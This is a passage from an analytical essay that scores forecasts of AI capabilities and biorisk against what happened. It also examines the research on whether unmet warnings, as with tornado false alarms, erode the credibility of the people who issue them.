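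Judged by how developers behaved, the forecast's timing was good. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections 22 months after the forecast, and OpenAI began treating a model as High in biology after almost exactly two years. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is the most generous test of the forecast, because "we cannot rule it out" means nearly the same as "substantial risk".

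Taken literally, the warning is still unresolved. To settle it, someone would have had to list the missing steps in 2023 and have specialists check a later model's answer on each one. Amodei offered senators a private briefing but described the findings in public only at a "very coarse level", for obvious security reasons. Active Site's laboratory trial doesn't settle it either, because the trial measured whether novices could do the physical work, while Amodei was talking about expertise that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The absence of an attack wouldn't count against the warning, because the warning was about how many people would be technically able to carry one out.

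The forecast had a condition about guardrails, and developers did add safeguards, so a strict reader could also say that it lapsed. Someone could still have graded it by testing models with their safeguards off, but Amodei didn't specify that.

Press coverage made the warning simpler and harsher. According to IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, Amodei feared that people could use AI to create bioweapons "in as little as two years". That wording gives only the early end of the window and omits the guardrails. A reader who remembered only this version might have called the warning a false alarm in the summer of 2025, when the original window was just beginning.

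*AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* gives a more precise date, with a median forecast of late 2025 for AI that can support novices in acquiring and deploying biological weapons. But it is just as hard to agree on whether the forecast came true, because "support" could mean helping a novice write a better plan or produce a finished weapon.

### Too late on the test, too early in the laboratory

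*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey forecast with a much clearer test of whether it came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the sample as 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the typical forecast was about five years too late, or more.

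The respondents also forecast the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test by early 2026. AI had already met that condition when the study came out, so by the experts' reasoning the risk had increased fivefold.

Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts in connection with Active Site's trial, their median for a large outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3% rather than the higher figure, though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. Some may not have heard about o3's result, and others may have decided that the test mattered less once a model had passed it. That decision would have some justification, since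 Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that even tests designed around practical lab skills miss many complications of real work. But if forecasters lower a test's importance every time a model passes it, no result will ever raise their estimate of the risk. They should write down beforehand how much a pass would change their estimate, and explain why if it doesn't.

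The second group made a large mistake in the opposite direction, overestimating how many novices with chatbots would complete all three core tasks in Active Site's trial. The median virologist predicted 40% and the median superforecaster 16%, but about 5% did. The forecasters also overestimated how well novices would do without chatbots, so part of their error came from misjudging laboratory work rather than AI.

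Across all 77 forecasters, the original median forecast for mid-2025 was 27%. After learning the result, the forecasters gave a median of 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. They no longer expected, even by 2030, the level of success they had first forecast for 2025, so by their own revised view the first forecast was at least five years too early. That error is about as large as the one on the virology test, but in the other direction.

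The revised figures may be too low, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back. Repeating the trial once could show whether the forecasters have overcorrected.

### Forecasting OpenAI's own risk levels

AI Digest, a publication that tracks AI progress, runs a yearly AI forecasting survey that anyone can take. The 2025 survey covered benchmark scores, company revenue, public concern, and whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 people took part. Many were fairly new to AI work, and half of the participants expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

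At the time, OpenAI's framework had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. The table gives the median probability for each increase by the end of 2025, and the Brier score calculated from it.

| Risk area | Increase | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
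| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. Most of the penalty comes from the biological and chemical question. Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts, and that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the threshold for a "high" rating.

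That conclusion is probably too strong. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, but only as a precaution. That reasonably counts as a "yes" to a question about OpenAI's classification, but it doesn't show that novices had gained the ability. If a precautionary classification hadn't counted, the answer would have been "no" and the average score would have improved from 0.26 to 0.12, making the forecasters look quite skilled. They may have judged the technology well but failed to foresee how cautious OpenAI would be.

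OpenAI also complicated the scoring in April 2025, four months into the window, when it replaced the framework on which the questions depended. For example, nobody could score the persuasion forecast, although people had spent time on it and the danger remained.

Sources disagree about the starting levels. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* lists OpenAI's o1-preview model as medium in cybersecurity and low in biological and chemical risks, while Epoch AI lists the reverse. If cybersecurity had started at medium, an increase would have required a rating of high, and the answer would have been "no" because OpenAI didn't treat a model as High in cybersecurity until February 2026. Metaculus' *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025*, a version of the question on a public forecasting site, asks whether OpenAI will report a score of "Medium or higher" by 31 December 2025. That wording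 agrees with Epoch AI's account, and the question can be resolved without knowing the starting level. Metaculus' *OpenAI flags medium AI model autonomy risk by 2025* uses the same form, and both questions resolved as "yes".

The survey's clearest evidence about a dangerous skill came from Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. The best score was 35% when the survey began. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, but the actual score was 82%. Some respondents hadn't extrapolated the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny. A forecast of a published score depends partly on whether the company publishes it, so if secrecy seems likely, forecasters should give separate probabilities for the score and its publication.

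Forecasts for the other four benchmarks were more accurate. The median forecast was almost exactly right for machine-learning research tasks and difficult mathematics, too low for operating a computer (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and too high for fixing software (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). The respondents missed badly on hacking, but they didn't consistently underestimate progress.

A median from a long survey also combines forecasts made with different information. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that later entries were generally more bullish. A careful scorer would judge each forecast against what was public on the day it was made.

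Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the group, registered predictions on 13 December 2024 and later graded them on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The group as a whole also underestimated revenue, forecasting a combined $16 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion. It expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

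AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the next survey, on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its final results will come after the end of the year, but readers can already look up the participants' answers.

### An AI research intern by September 2026

OpenAI set a date for automating some of its own research. This matters for safety because AI that speeds up AI research could leave less time to prepare for other dangers. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying in October 2025 that it was "plausible" the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026. Altman gave a date of March 2028 for "a legitimate AI researcher".

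*OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026) reported on 6 September 2026 that OpenAI had announced success on time. Altman repeated the claim at a developer event later that month, according to *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026).

By OpenAI's own account, the forecast came true almost exactly on time. But Altman's 2025 statement didn't specify what an intern could do. OpenAI's announcement described a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". If OpenAI had also required the system to notice when a task was badly defined, the forecast might have failed. OpenAI also chose how much money and computing power to spend on the goal, so the date was partly a project deadline.

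Some outside evidence makes the claim believable. METR's 50% time horizon for public models in November was up to 27 hours, which is more than three eight-hour working days. But METR's tasks differ from OpenAI's daily research, and the result doesn't show that OpenAI's system would pass a test designed by someone else.

OpenAI could do better with its March 2028 goal by publishing a definition of "a legitimate AI researcher" now, with a sample of tasks and a required success rate, and letting an outside group judge whether it met the goal.

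### The moving date for automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published an unusually full record of how its forecasts have changed. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past forecasts by the group's best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo. The early forecasts are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Later forecasts use two narrower milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

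| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median or central view |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 |

The forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, but they shouldn't be read as a single trend because the milestone changed twice. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made a real revision, moving the date for the same milestone by more than a year. Comparing the August 2025 forecast with the November 2026 one also compares AGI with something narrower.

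In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also changed their method. They had relied on METR's time horizons but could not tell which one, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder, so in August they added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI was speeding up software engineers. Their dates became only slightly earlier, but they felt more confident in them.

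Three months later the forecast changed sharply. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. This is a serious failure for the model if the figure of 1.7 is right, but METR's estimate was rough. METR thought overall progress could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. Near the lower end, AI's contribution would be much smaller, and the model would have given it a much higher probability.

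The 2027 deadline in Kokotajlo's original forecast has not arrived, so neither the lengthening in 2025 nor the shortening in 2026 shows whether that forecast was correct. People can already grade the smaller predictions in *AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they revised this to about 75%.

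The scenario has AI fully automating coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 32 months and happen in December 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months and happen in August 2027. These estimates assume a constant pace, but in February Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a slowdown in computing power and hiring to delay full automation until mid-2028.

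The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. *AI 2027* predicted that the top score on a software benchmark would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. Progress on METR's time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as the forecasters' intended curve but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. A forecaster who finds such an error should correct it openly but still report the score for the published version, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did, because readers had relied on it.

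### Eighteen months of test scores

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of forecasts from the preceding 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that when a company leader predicted something within six months, readers should have expected it in six to 18 months.

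Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute organises. Todd joined it in August 2025 and was more bullish than most members.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
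| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one such problem in September 2026, roughly 28 years earlier. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

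Todd explains two of the mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and many of Todd's forecasts assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. Todd had also misjudged how test scores rise. When models are improving steadily, an increase from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who expects the next step after 10% to be 12% will predict a date that is far too late.

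These errors are less independent than they look, because underestimating a single acceleration would make the forecasts for mathematics, programming and time horizons too late. A sudden slowdown could likewise make a whole set of forecasts too early.

The errors in the table also give little direct information about danger. FrontierMath has no obvious connection to biological weapons. Time horizons and programming are more relevant to hacking, where AI Digest's respondents made the same kind of error. For capabilities that a model can use entirely on a computer, a forecaster has good reason to take the recent, faster trend seriously. A wet-lab forecast also needs evidence about people's manual skill in the lab.

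### Why late errors show up first

If a capability forecast for 2030 has arrived by December 2026, the forecast was too late, but no forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too early until that year has passed. The record so far therefore makes the forecasts look more one-sided than they are. Suppose someone gives 2030 as the median date for ten capabilities and is perfectly calibrated, so about five will arrive before then and five after. If two arrive by 2026, the record at that point will show two forecasts that were too late and none that were too early.

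Williams and colleagues asked experts about 13 capability scenarios, including one about a virology test, and most expected these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute confirmed that AI had reached the virology capability and thought it had probably reached another, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. Both forecasts count as too late. Some of the remaining forecasts may prove too early, but nobody will know for years.

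A fairer comparison uses only forecasts whose windows have closed. Among these, the results are more mixed:

| Forecast | What settled it | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench score by the end of 2025 | Published test score | Too late |
| Software benchmark by the end of 2025 | Published test score | Too early |
| OpenAI raises its biological and chemical level in 2025 | OpenAI's classification | Too late, if precautionary treatment counts |
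| OpenAI builds a research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI's announcement | On time |
| Chatbots help novices in a 2025 laboratory trial | Trial result | Too early |
| AI supplies the missing steps for a biological attack by July 2026 | No agreed event | Depends on the event |

Some of the tendency to predict capabilities too late remains. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath has less than a month to run, and its error of more than 60 points is far too large to explain by the choice of forecasts. But anyone who used only the forecasts that AI has already overtaken would conclude that experts always predict capabilities too late, and would have been badly wrong about Active Site's trial.

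The most publicized forecasts tend to err in the opposite direction, with dates that are too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. As of August 2026, five of its 12 predictions had been settled, and only one of those, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, had come true. The failures included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code and become smarter than any human by dates that have passed. A bold claim with a close deadline is more likely to attract attention and also more likely to fail. Someone who read only the ledger would therefore think that AI forecasters are nearly always too early, the opposite of the impression Todd gives.

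Graders can also disagree about what happened. AI Forecast Ledger counts the prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. Lifland and Kokotajlo rated a similar passage in *AI 2027*, which said that AIs in 2025 would "function more like employees", as fairly accurate. Neither prediction specifies how many agents must do how much work, so readers can't tell from the two verdicts which forecaster knew more.

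It would be better for forecasters to keep separate records for test scores, developers' classifications, laboratory trials and actual harm, and to correct each kind of forecast by its own past errors. Moving every date by the same amount can fix one forecast and worsen another. Shifting all biological forecasts five years earlier would have roughly corrected the forecast about the virology test but made the one about novices in the laboratory even less accurate. There are still too few resolved forecasts of harm to calculate a correction for them.

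## What do unmet warnings cost in credibility?

When a warning goes unmet, people may ignore the next one. Psychologists have called this the cry-wolf effect since Shlomo Breznitz's work on false alarms in the 1980s. Researchers often find it in laboratory experiments, but studies of real tornado warnings have produced conflicting evidence, and hardly anyone has measured it for warnings about AI. Fear of the effect also does harm, because experts who expect blame for a false alarm may not warn at all.

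### False alarms in the laboratory

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes an experiment in which 354 students each managed an imaginary road maintenance company for 60 nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20%. Most of the students got advice from a computer aid, which recommended salting when the chance of a freeze was above 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the student's group. About half of those who got advice also saw the probability of a freeze. The temperature fell below freezing on 18 nights.

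| Aid advises salt at | False alarms | Missed freezes | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 warnings | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

The most cautious aid never missed a freeze, but students who got only its advice did no better than students who had only a temperature forecast, whose expected cost was also $1,084. The students who got only the cautious aid's advice had an average trust in the forecasts of 2.3 out of 6, compared with 2.6 for the students whose aid gave the fewest false alarms.

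LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, conclude that slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no significant difference to compliance or to the quality of decisions, whereas stating a probability improved both. Raising the aid's warning threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms but added four misses, and it saved students only about $16 a night. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the probability saved them about $59.

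The false alarm ratio in this experiment varied only from 53% to 68%, so the results don't show what happens at 10% or 95%. The damage may also come early. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false warning of an approaching emergency vehicle later moved over more slowly than drivers who had received only true ones, but a second false warning made no further difference. Results from other driving experiments are mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that drivers ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable, and it cites simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same when the false alarm rate changed.

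### Tornado warnings in practice

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so if the cry-wolf effect is strong outside the laboratory, it should be visible there. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared deaths and injuries across areas with different false alarm ratios. After they controlled for factors such as tornado strength and lead time, a rise of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. This is a large effect, but they didn't observe how people responded to the warnings.

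For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues phoned households in the affected county after each of 17 storms between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month, and completed 804 interviews. People in counties with a higher official false alarm ratio were less likely to have protected themselves. The results imply that each 10-point rise in the ratio cuts the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, enough to lower a 50% chance of acting to 45%. Having no family emergency plan cut the odds by about 54%, as much as a rise of nearly 40 points in the ratio.

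People didn't seem to know how often warnings in their area were false alarms. About 65% rated the frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the official false-alarm ratio was above 50% in most of those areas. After Trainor and colleagues controlled for other factors, the official ratio didn't predict these ratings, and the ratings didn't predict who took action.

People may lose confidence through experience without being able to put a number on it. But the counties could also have differed in some other way. Because the 804 interviews covered only 17 storms, they give much less evidence about counties than they seem to. The storms ranged from a false alarm in Denver to a violent tornado in Kansas, and the analysis didn't account for their strength. Trainor and colleagues urge considerable caution.

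*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect of the official false-alarm ratio in a 2016 survey of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. Participants guessed that about 39% of their tornado warnings were false alarms, but the average for their counties was close to 88%. The table puts the results of both surveys on the same scale.

| False alarm ratio 10 points higher | Change in the odds of protective action |
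|---|---|
| Official ratio, Trainor and colleagues | 18% lower |
| Official ratio, Lim and colleagues | 3–6% higher, but not statistically significant |
| Perceived ratio, Lim and colleagues | 8% higher |

Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement over the official ratio, because the margins of error in Lim and colleagues' results allow for a drop of at most about 6%, compared with 18% in the earlier survey. The results may differ because most of Lim and colleagues' participants lived in places where nearly every warning failed. If the first few false alarms have most of the effect, as the study of drivers suggests, raising the ratio from 80% to 90% may change very little.

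Oddly, people who perceived more false alarms were also more likely to act. Perhaps those who follow warnings closely both notice more failures and take more precautions. Other researchers have found the opposite, so this result is weak evidence that false alarms do any good.

How accurate people think warnings are seems to affect their trust in the forecaster. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) surveyed people across a region and found that those who thought their warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less. People with less trust were also less likely to say they would take shelter after a hypothetical warning. Perceptions of accuracy depended partly on the actual record of warnings and tornadoes where people lived. False alarms could therefore plausibly lead to inaction, though the survey recorded what people said they would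 do rather than what they did.

Warning less often to protect trust can backfire, because missed events also damage trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that failures to warn of the eruptions at Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 drew lasting criticism. False alarms can be easier to forgive. Lim and colleagues' participants said they felt more relief and gratitude, but no more anger, when a tornado didn't come. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings, though 38% said they would second-guess them.

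Together, the tornado studies suggest that false alarms probably reduce trust somewhat and may lead to deaths, but that a warning system can keep much of its audience even when most of its warnings are false alarms. People who issue AI warnings can't count on the same tolerance. People in Oklahoma know that tornadoes are real and can shelter from one in minutes, whereas a hospital acting on an AI warning may have to spend months preparing for something that nobody has seen before.

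### Warnings that nobody gives

In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) report ten studies with 5,342 participants. They found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but enormous risks because they expect to be blamed if nothing happens.

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. Participants who would have to warn under their own names rated their likelihood of warning at 4.56 out of 7, compared with 5.25 for those who could warn anonymously.

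Another study compared a 1% chance that a storm would kill 100 million people with a 99% chance that it would kill one million. The expected number of deaths is about the same, but participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when the storm was unlikely. Local policymakers also preferred anonymity more strongly when a risk was unlikely. When 500 AI researchers considered risks from advanced AI, they worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely catastrophe than for warning of a likely but smaller harm.

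The decisions were hypothetical and the differences modest. Even in the public version of the virus study, the average answer slightly favored warning. But the fear behind the answers seems well founded. Judges and lawyers asked by Caviola and colleagues to assess a decision to warn considered it less justified if the event then didn't happen, although the warner could not have known that it wouldn't.

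Caviola and colleagues recommend anonymous warning systems. These would make it easier to speak up, but an anonymous warner has no track record. An institution could solve this by giving each expert a permanent pseudonym and publishing the scores for their warnings under it.

They also suggest asking experts for risk estimates routinely, so that nobody has to volunteer an alarming one. Similarly, the EU Code already requires every signatory to estimate when it will pass its next risk tier. A company that gives an early date is then only answering a question its competitors have to answer too. If the estimates stay confidential, though, the public still gets no warning.

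People were also more willing to warn if someone else already had. The first person to warn therefore takes the greatest risk to their reputation, and may do the most good by making it safer for others to follow.

### How many false alarms is a warning worth?

Under the cost-loss rule, precautions are worth taking when the probability is above their cost divided by the loss they would avoid. The rule also shows why good warnings often go unmet. If precautions cost 10 and would avoid a loss of 200, the threshold is 5%, as it was for the laboratory supplier. The table shows the results of 100 separate warnings with these figures.

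| Probability of the event | Unmet warnings | Cost of acting every time | Loss from never acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 5% | 95 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 90 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 40% | 60 | 1,000 | 8,000 |

If 10% of warnings come true, people who act on every warning save 1,000 overall, even though nine in ten of their precautions turn out to be unnecessary. This assumes that the precautions prevent the whole loss. If they would prevent only half of it, the loss avoided is 100 and the break-even rate rises to 10%.

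Some people who worry about AI risk argue that an honest warning can be worth giving even if it probably won't come true. If a wolf attack is 100 times as bad as a wasted trip to the sheep, villagers should accept up to 99 false alarms for every real attack. The boy in the fable deserved to lose their trust because he lied, but someone who honestly reports a small chance of a wolf has done nothing wrong when no wolf appears. On this view, AI safety advocates are wrong to rush to insist that none of them ever gave an unmet warning, because they are accepting that even one is shameful. It would be better to collect each warner's forecasts and score them properly.

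In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, Kat Woods describes a boy whose every alarm warns of a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers call him an alarmist after the first alarm, when there is no wolf, and nobody comes for the third, when there is one. They overreacted, since two unmet 5% warnings are almost no evidence against him. But if hundreds of independent 5% warnings went unmet, his estimates would almost certainly be too high.

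The argument also assumes that the person who gives a warning and the people who respond have the same amount to lose. Suppose a wolf attack would be 100 times as bad for the shepherd as a trip to help, so he wants help at any probability above 1%. For his neighbours, an attack would be only 10 times as bad as a trip, so going is worthwhile only above 10%. He raises 100 alarms, of which 90 have a 2% chance of being real and ten have a 40% chance. If he just shouts "wolf" each time, his neighbours will learn that about 6% of his alarms are real and sensibly ignore them all, including the ten that were worth a trip.

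People can understand probability and still ignore such warnings. A commenter on the parable compares a bare alarm raised at a 5% chance to a car alarm, which people ignore because it goes off too easily.

If the shepherd states the probability each time, his neighbours can come for the ten serious alarms, which on average account for four of the roughly six attacks. They still won't come for the others unless he offers them something in return. An institute that warns of AI-enabled attacks has a similar problem, because it considers the harm to the whole country, while a hospital considers mainly the harm to itself. If the institute wants hospitals to prepare for a danger that is too unlikely to justify the cost to them, it should ask the government to pay part of that cost.

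Another objection is that listeners may overreact to false alarms, even if they shouldn't, so warners should save their credibility for when it matters most. This is reasonable when the evidence is about to improve, because waiting a month for a trial result may turn a 5% warning into a 40% one. It is risky as a general policy because the warner has to know in advance which danger will turn out to be real, and each month of silence leaves everyone who needs to prepare with a month less to do it.

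### Have AI warnings been false alarms?

At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". On the same panel, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo compared their fears to earlier panics about trains and electricity. Checking Roose's complaint requires the record of AI warnings, whereas checking Guo's requires evidence of what people usually say when a technology is new.

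Guo's comparison is weak because it relies on fears of local harm. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers had good reason to fear overhead electric wires. A better comparison is the Y2K bug, a flaw that could make computers misread the year 2000. That warning had an exact date, and when few serious failures followed, many people remembered it as a panic. But programmers had spent years fixing the flaw, so the warning was probably self-defeating, at least in part.

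As for Roose's complaint, the AI warnings that critics most often call false alarms turn out to be several different kinds of statement:

| Statement | Deadline | Has it failed? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays the full release of GPT-2 over possible misuse (2019) | None | It made no forecast |
| Open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models (2023) | None for any harm | It can't fail |
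| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, expects smarter-than-human AI in 5 to 20 years (2023) | 2043 | Not yet |
| Dario Amodei warns the Senate that AI may supply the missing steps for biological attacks (2023) | July 2026 | No agreed test |

OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-2, an early language model, while it studied the risk of misinformation and similar misuse, not the end of the world. People often mock the company for thinking the model too dangerous to release, because it now looks harmless. Critics can fairly argue that the precaution was excessive, but not that a prediction failed.

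The same confusion affects the 2023 statements. People can ask for a pause or for regulation without believing that disaster is certain otherwise, just as they can buy insurance without believing that their house will burn down. But the pause letter was easy to misread this way because it gave neither a probability nor a date. A reader couldn't tell whether the signatories feared a 5% chance of catastrophe over 30 years or a 90% chance within two.

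Some proposals were poorly judged. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposed strict rules for models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations, which it said could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. At least one such model, Meta's Llama 2-70B, was already free to download. The proposal wasn't a forecast, but it set a low threshold for concern, and people who have since used many such models without incident have some reason to discount the next threshold.

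In late 2024 a supporter of AI safety work asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and decided that none of the replies qualified. This is weak evidence that no such predictions exist, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them were sympathetic to AI safety, and the person who asked also judged the replies. Still, people who accuse the field of raising false alarms seldom cite a dated prediction that failed.

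Some public forecasts about AI have failed, such as the claim that it would soon make radiologists obsolete, but most of these were boasts about progress rather than warnings of danger. The closest thing to a refuted forecast of a dangerous capability is probably the one about Active Site's laboratory trial, where experts and superforecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with chatbots would succeed. An accurate record would also include warnings that were met. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its models were becoming dangerous in cybersecurity, and nine months later it found that Astra had reached its highest threshold.

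The charge that AI safety advocates cried wolf is mostly unproven, but the advocates deserve little credit for that. Few of their predictions have been refuted, partly because they made few that could be proved wrong.

Making fewer and less specific forecasts is unlikely to work, though one supporter advises it because it gives critics less to attack. The 1982 notice about the Long Valley volcano gave no date or probability, and the town still treated it as a false alarm. In the case of GPT-2, OpenAI made no prediction, and people still say it was wrong. A vague warning can't be refuted, but listeners can still set their own deadline and decide it has passed. The warner then has no agreed standard for defending the record.

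The same supporter did set a deadline for the movement as a whole, saying that critics may fairly accuse it of having cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not emerged by about January 2035. That answers Roose better than a vague warning would, but few listeners will want to wait ten years to judge the movement. Forecasts about particular capabilities, with earlier deadlines, could be checked sooner.

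It is also hard to say whose credibility an unmet warning damages. Estimates of the danger from AI range from almost zero to near certainty, and a listener who treats everyone in the debate as one "movement" may blame a cautious forecaster for someone else's exaggeration. Keeping a separate record of each named person's warnings would make that mistake less likely.

Very few studies have directly measured how much credibility AI warnings have lost. Roose reported an impression rather than survey results. The closest measurement is Caviola and colleagues' study of AI researchers, which shows that the researchers fear criticism. It does not show that unmet warnings have made anyone trust them less. A survey could test this by asking the same people, before and after a well-publicised AI forecast reaches its deadline, how likely they would be to act on the next one.

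### What limits the damage?

Stating a probability is the best-supported way to protect a warner's credibility if the predicted event doesn't happen. In one of Caviola and colleagues' studies, participants found such a warner more trustworthy and less blameworthy when the warning had said how likely the event was.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested the effect on decisions. In the paper's first study, 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. The chance of the loss averaged 50%, so without a forecast it made sense to pay when protection cost 25 tokens and to take the risk when it cost 75. Some students saw the probability of loss for each round, some a recommendation, some both and some neither.

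Recommendations were better at getting students to stick with the choice that was usually right, while probabilities were better at getting them to depart from it when a particular round required it. Heeding most warnings requires that kind of departure. Bolton and Katok attribute the difference to the false certainty of recommendations, which sound as if the event will happen and so lose more influence when it doesn't. Giving students both captured most of the benefits of each.

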